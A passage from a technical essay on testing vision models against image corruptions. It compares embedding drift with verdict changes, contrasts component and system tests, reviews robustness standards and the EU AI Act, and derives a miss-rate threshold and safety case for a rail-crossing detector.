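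Richards applied seven corruptions at five severity levels to 2,000 road photographs. The last two columns are shares of all images and add up to the second column, apart from rounding.

| Corruption | Rank correlation of the two drifts | Verdict changed | Hazard verdict lost | Hazard verdict added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.71 | 10.8% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Downsampling | 0.62 | 5.9% | 4.1% | 1.8% |
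| Gaussian blur | 0.59 | 16.2% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Low light | 0.55 | 15.4% | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| Motion blur | 0.46 | 24.2% | 20.1% | 4.2% |
| Fog | 0.35 | 10.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Occlusion | 0.27 | 17.8% | 2.5% | 15.3% |

Embedding drift is therefore a poor substitute for checking the verdict, especially under fog and occlusion. The overall flip rate also doesn't show how many hazard warnings are lost, which matters for safety. JPEG compression and fog both change 10.8% of verdicts, but compression removes twice as many hazard warnings as fog does.

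Richards also derived that the margin drift is at most L times the embedding drift, where L is the distance between the embeddings of the leading hazardous and harmless descriptions. The derivation assumes that the leading descriptions stay the same, but under motion blur the leading hazardous one did so in only 31% of images. The limit holds without this assumption if L is the largest distance between the embeddings of any hazardous and any harmless description. It is still too loose to be of much practical use, because Richards estimated L at 0.70 to 1.10, while the plotted results suggest that 0.05 to 0.07 would have been enough.

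Like DeepBench's label-flip probability, these figures measure consistency with the model's verdict on the clean image, not correctness. Some lost warnings may therefore have been false alarms. Occlusion hid up to 60% of the image, and at that strength a new warning may be the right response. Richards' results show that corruptions change verdicts in different directions, but not what share of real hazards the model misses.

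### Component failures and system failures

A vision model's error may or may not lead to an accident. Suppose the detector at the crossing misses a person in 20% of foggy frames, and one detection within ten frames is enough to trigger the alarm. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the detector would miss a person in all ten frames about once in ten million cases. If it instead missed the same 20% of people in every frame, the alarm would fail in one case in five, even though the error rate per frame would be the same.

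Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, tested both levels. For the component test, they measured how accurately the network SegFormer segments street scenes. For the system test, the network DAVE-2 drove a simulated car by turning each camera image into steering and throttle commands. It drove ten roads at five strengths of each corruption, or 50 drives per corruption, in each of two simulators.

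| Corruption | Segmentation overlap (IoU) | Successful drives, Udacity | Successful drives, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Increased saturation | 0.65 | 68% | 46% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Snow barely affected segmentation but caused most drives in Udacity to fail, while impulse noise did the reverse. Across the 31 corruptions with scores in both tests, segmentation overlap has a correlation of 0.09 with the success rate in Udacity and −0.15 in Donkey Car. An engineer who ranked these corruptions by their damage to segmentation would learn almost nothing about which ones endanger the drive.

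The low correlations do not prove that component tests are uninformative, because the component and system tests used different networks and different images. Results from the two simulators have a correlation of only 0.30, even though both used a DAVE-2 driver. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect the cause is how the simulators model the car's movement. A matched experiment would feed SegFormer's output into a driving program and record the segmentation errors and the car's path in the same run.

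The drives also failed in different ways. In all 35 failures in Udacity's snow, the car left the road. All 27 failures with increased saturation in Donkey Car were timeouts, in which the car took more than 200 seconds. A car that crawls or stops is usually less dangerous than one that leaves its lane, but a success rate counts each as one failure. The same distinction arose in camera tracking, where some systems visibly lost track and others returned a wrong position without warning.

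### The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3

A team that chooses its measure and threshold after seeing the results can make almost any model pass. The December 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 (ISO, 2025), a standard on statistical tests of neural networks' robustness, addresses this problem. ISO uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

The draft follows a system through its life:

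1. **Planning.** The team shall specify robustness objectives and measures. It should derive the disturbances top-down, by dividing the intended domain into parts such as weather, lighting and road conditions.
2. **Development.** The team adjusts the list bottom-up, from observed data such as records of failures in the field. It shall define and justify thresholds before the assessment, including new ones for newly identified risks.
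3. **Testing.** The team shall test each disturbance separately where possible, and shall also test meaningful combinations.
4. **Deployment.** If the hardware requires different arithmetic, such as 8-bit numbers, the team should check that the model still meets the thresholds.
5. **Operation.** The team shall regularly collect representative data and test the model against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher.

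For the crossing, the top-down list would include fog and darkness. Spider webs would probably be added bottom-up, after a technician found one on the lens. The mandatory test of combinations would cover a wet lens in fog.

The draft should require retesting after a change of arithmetic, because converting a model to 8 bits can raise its errors on corrupted images while its error on clean images hardly changes, as happened in *CrowdCC*. A team could meet every current requirement in the draft and still miss such a change until it collected data in operation.

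The draft sets no numerical threshold. The team must choose one based on the task, the domain, the specific use and existing good practice. Under one of the draft's pass rules, a system is robust if its performance drops by less than the threshold. With a threshold of 5.5 percentage points, detector B would pass because its error rises from 10% to 15%, and detector A would fail because its error rises from 2% to 8%, even though A's error rate is still lower than B's. A team that uses this rule therefore also needs a limit on the error rate itself.

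The pass rules also compare the measured value with the threshold, without requiring a confidence bound. A detector that failed one of 20 tests would meet a 6% limit, although the upper 95% confidence bound on its failure rate is 21.6%. The team can avoid this by requiring in its plan that the upper bound meet the threshold.

ISO is cautious about measures that do not count failures. Its draft allows methods based on how well the data separate into classes, or on how strongly the network's output surface curves, only for comparing models. The same restriction would suit embedding drift.

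National members finished voting on the draft on 28 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's project page, *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* (ISS). StandICT.eu's standards catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 AI*, still listed it as a draft in September 2026. No final version appears to have been published, so the requirements may still change.

### Other standards and the EU AI Act

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers road vehicles that behave dangerously even though no part is broken, such as a car whose working camera faces a low sun. Under the standard, the manufacturer identifies the conditions that trigger such behaviour, sets criteria for acceptable risk, and shows that the remaining risk from both known and unknown scenarios meets those criteria. Corruption tests help mainly with known conditions, because a team can simulate only what it has thought of and has to find the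 other conditions through field driving.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies this kind of reasoning to AI in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements for the AI component, controls on its training and test data, and an argument linking the evidence to those requirements. It also covers monitoring after release. Under EASA's machine learning guidance, an aircraft manufacturer should define the model's operating domain, show that the data cover it, and test the model in normal and adverse conditions.

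None of these documents sets a maximum error rate for corrupted images. Numerical limits, where they exist, usually apply to the whole system. For large passenger aircraft, certification guidance allows a catastrophic failure condition about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this through operation alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, so manufacturers depend on redundant equipment and analysis as well as tests.

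Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which developers can support with backup or fail-safe plans, and their instructions for use must state their accuracy. The article sets no numerical limit. Cars, aircraft and railway systems come under their own product laws, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly.

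The EU postponed these duties in 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028. The law presumes that a system complies if it meets the relevant European harmonised standards, but only one of these, on quality management, was available by October 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute, still lists the standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, as a draft. ISO also still listed its new specifications on functional safety and AI as drafts in June 2026.

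### Deriving a threshold from the tolerable risk

The standards don't set a maximum miss rate, so the operator has to derive one from the harm it is willing to risk. Suppose 20 people a year are on the crossing's tracks after the barriers close, and the operator tolerates one undetected person in 50 years. That is 0.02 people a year, so the system may miss at most 0.1% of the people on the tracks.

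In the earlier example, the detector misses 1.9% of people overall, of which clear weather contributes 0.9 points, rain 0.4 and fog 0.6. A signaller watches the same video and notices 90% of those the detector misses. If this were true in all weather, 0.19% of people would remain undetected, or one in 26 years. But the signaller depends on the same camera. If fog reduces the share noticed to 20%, the undetected share rises to

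0.9% × 0.1 + 0.4% × 0.1 + 0.6% × 0.8 = 0.61%,

or one person in eight years. Even a detector that was perfect in fog would not help enough, because clear and rainy weather alone contribute 0.13%.

A radar that misses 5% of people in any weather, independently of the camera, would reduce the share of people who go undetected to 1.9% × 0.05 = 0.095%, just within the 0.1% limit. With this radar, the detector may miss up to 2% of people overall. Misses in clear and rainy weather account for 1.3 percentage points of this, which leaves 0.7 for fog. Since fog accounts for 2% of use, the highest tolerable miss rate in fog is 0.7%/2% = 35%.

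Raising the clear-weather miss rate from 1% to 1.5% would add 0.45 points to the overall rate and exceed the limit, although 1.5% might look excellent in a benchmark table, where 35% would look unacceptable. The thresholds depend on the backup, the weather and the number of people, so another site cannot simply adopt them. Because the margin is small, the team would need many tests to bring the upper confidence bound below 2%.

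### The corruption test in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A corruption test supports some of the claims in a safety case. The table shows one way to divide the evidence for the crossing.

| Question | Evidence from the corruption suite | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
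| How common is fog when people are on the tracks? | None | Weather records and logs of people on the tracks |
| How often does the detector miss people in fog? | An estimate for simulated fog | Staged tests and field trials in real fog |
| Does the system notice a blocked camera? | Images of simulated blockages | Timed tests with the installed camera |
| Do trains stop after an alarm? | None | Tests of the alarm, radio link, signals and brakes |
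| Does an update make the detector worse? | The same tests before and after | Trials of the updated system at the site |

Field trials check the parts the suite leaves out, such as automatic exposure and radio link delay. They also test whether the team's list of disturbances is complete, so they should run for at least one full year.

Fault detection needs its own error rates. Suppose something blocks the camera in 0.1% of hours, and a monitor raises an alarm in 95% of blocked hours and 1% of clear ones. Only about 9% of its alarms would be genuine, and staff might stop responding to them. A team that tested the monitor on equal numbers of blocked and clear images would find 99% of its alarms genuine and could easily miss the problem.

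A fallback is useful only if it works in the conditions in which the detector fails. ISO recognises handing control to an operator as a way to achieve robustness. The assessment can then focus on how well the system detects conditions outside its domain, but the safety case also has to show that the operator has enough time and information to act. At the crossing, even an accurate warning is too late if it arrives after the train has passed its last safe braking point.

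Monitoring continues after installation because lamps, vegetation, cameras and software change. With 20 people a year on the tracks, it would take 15 years to collect from real incidents the 299 failure-free cases that support a failure rate below 1%. Staff can instead place dummies on the closed track in different weather and label randomly saved frames. If the miss rate exceeds its threshold, staff should follow a rule agreed in advance, such as running trains more slowly in fog until a new version has passed the tests.
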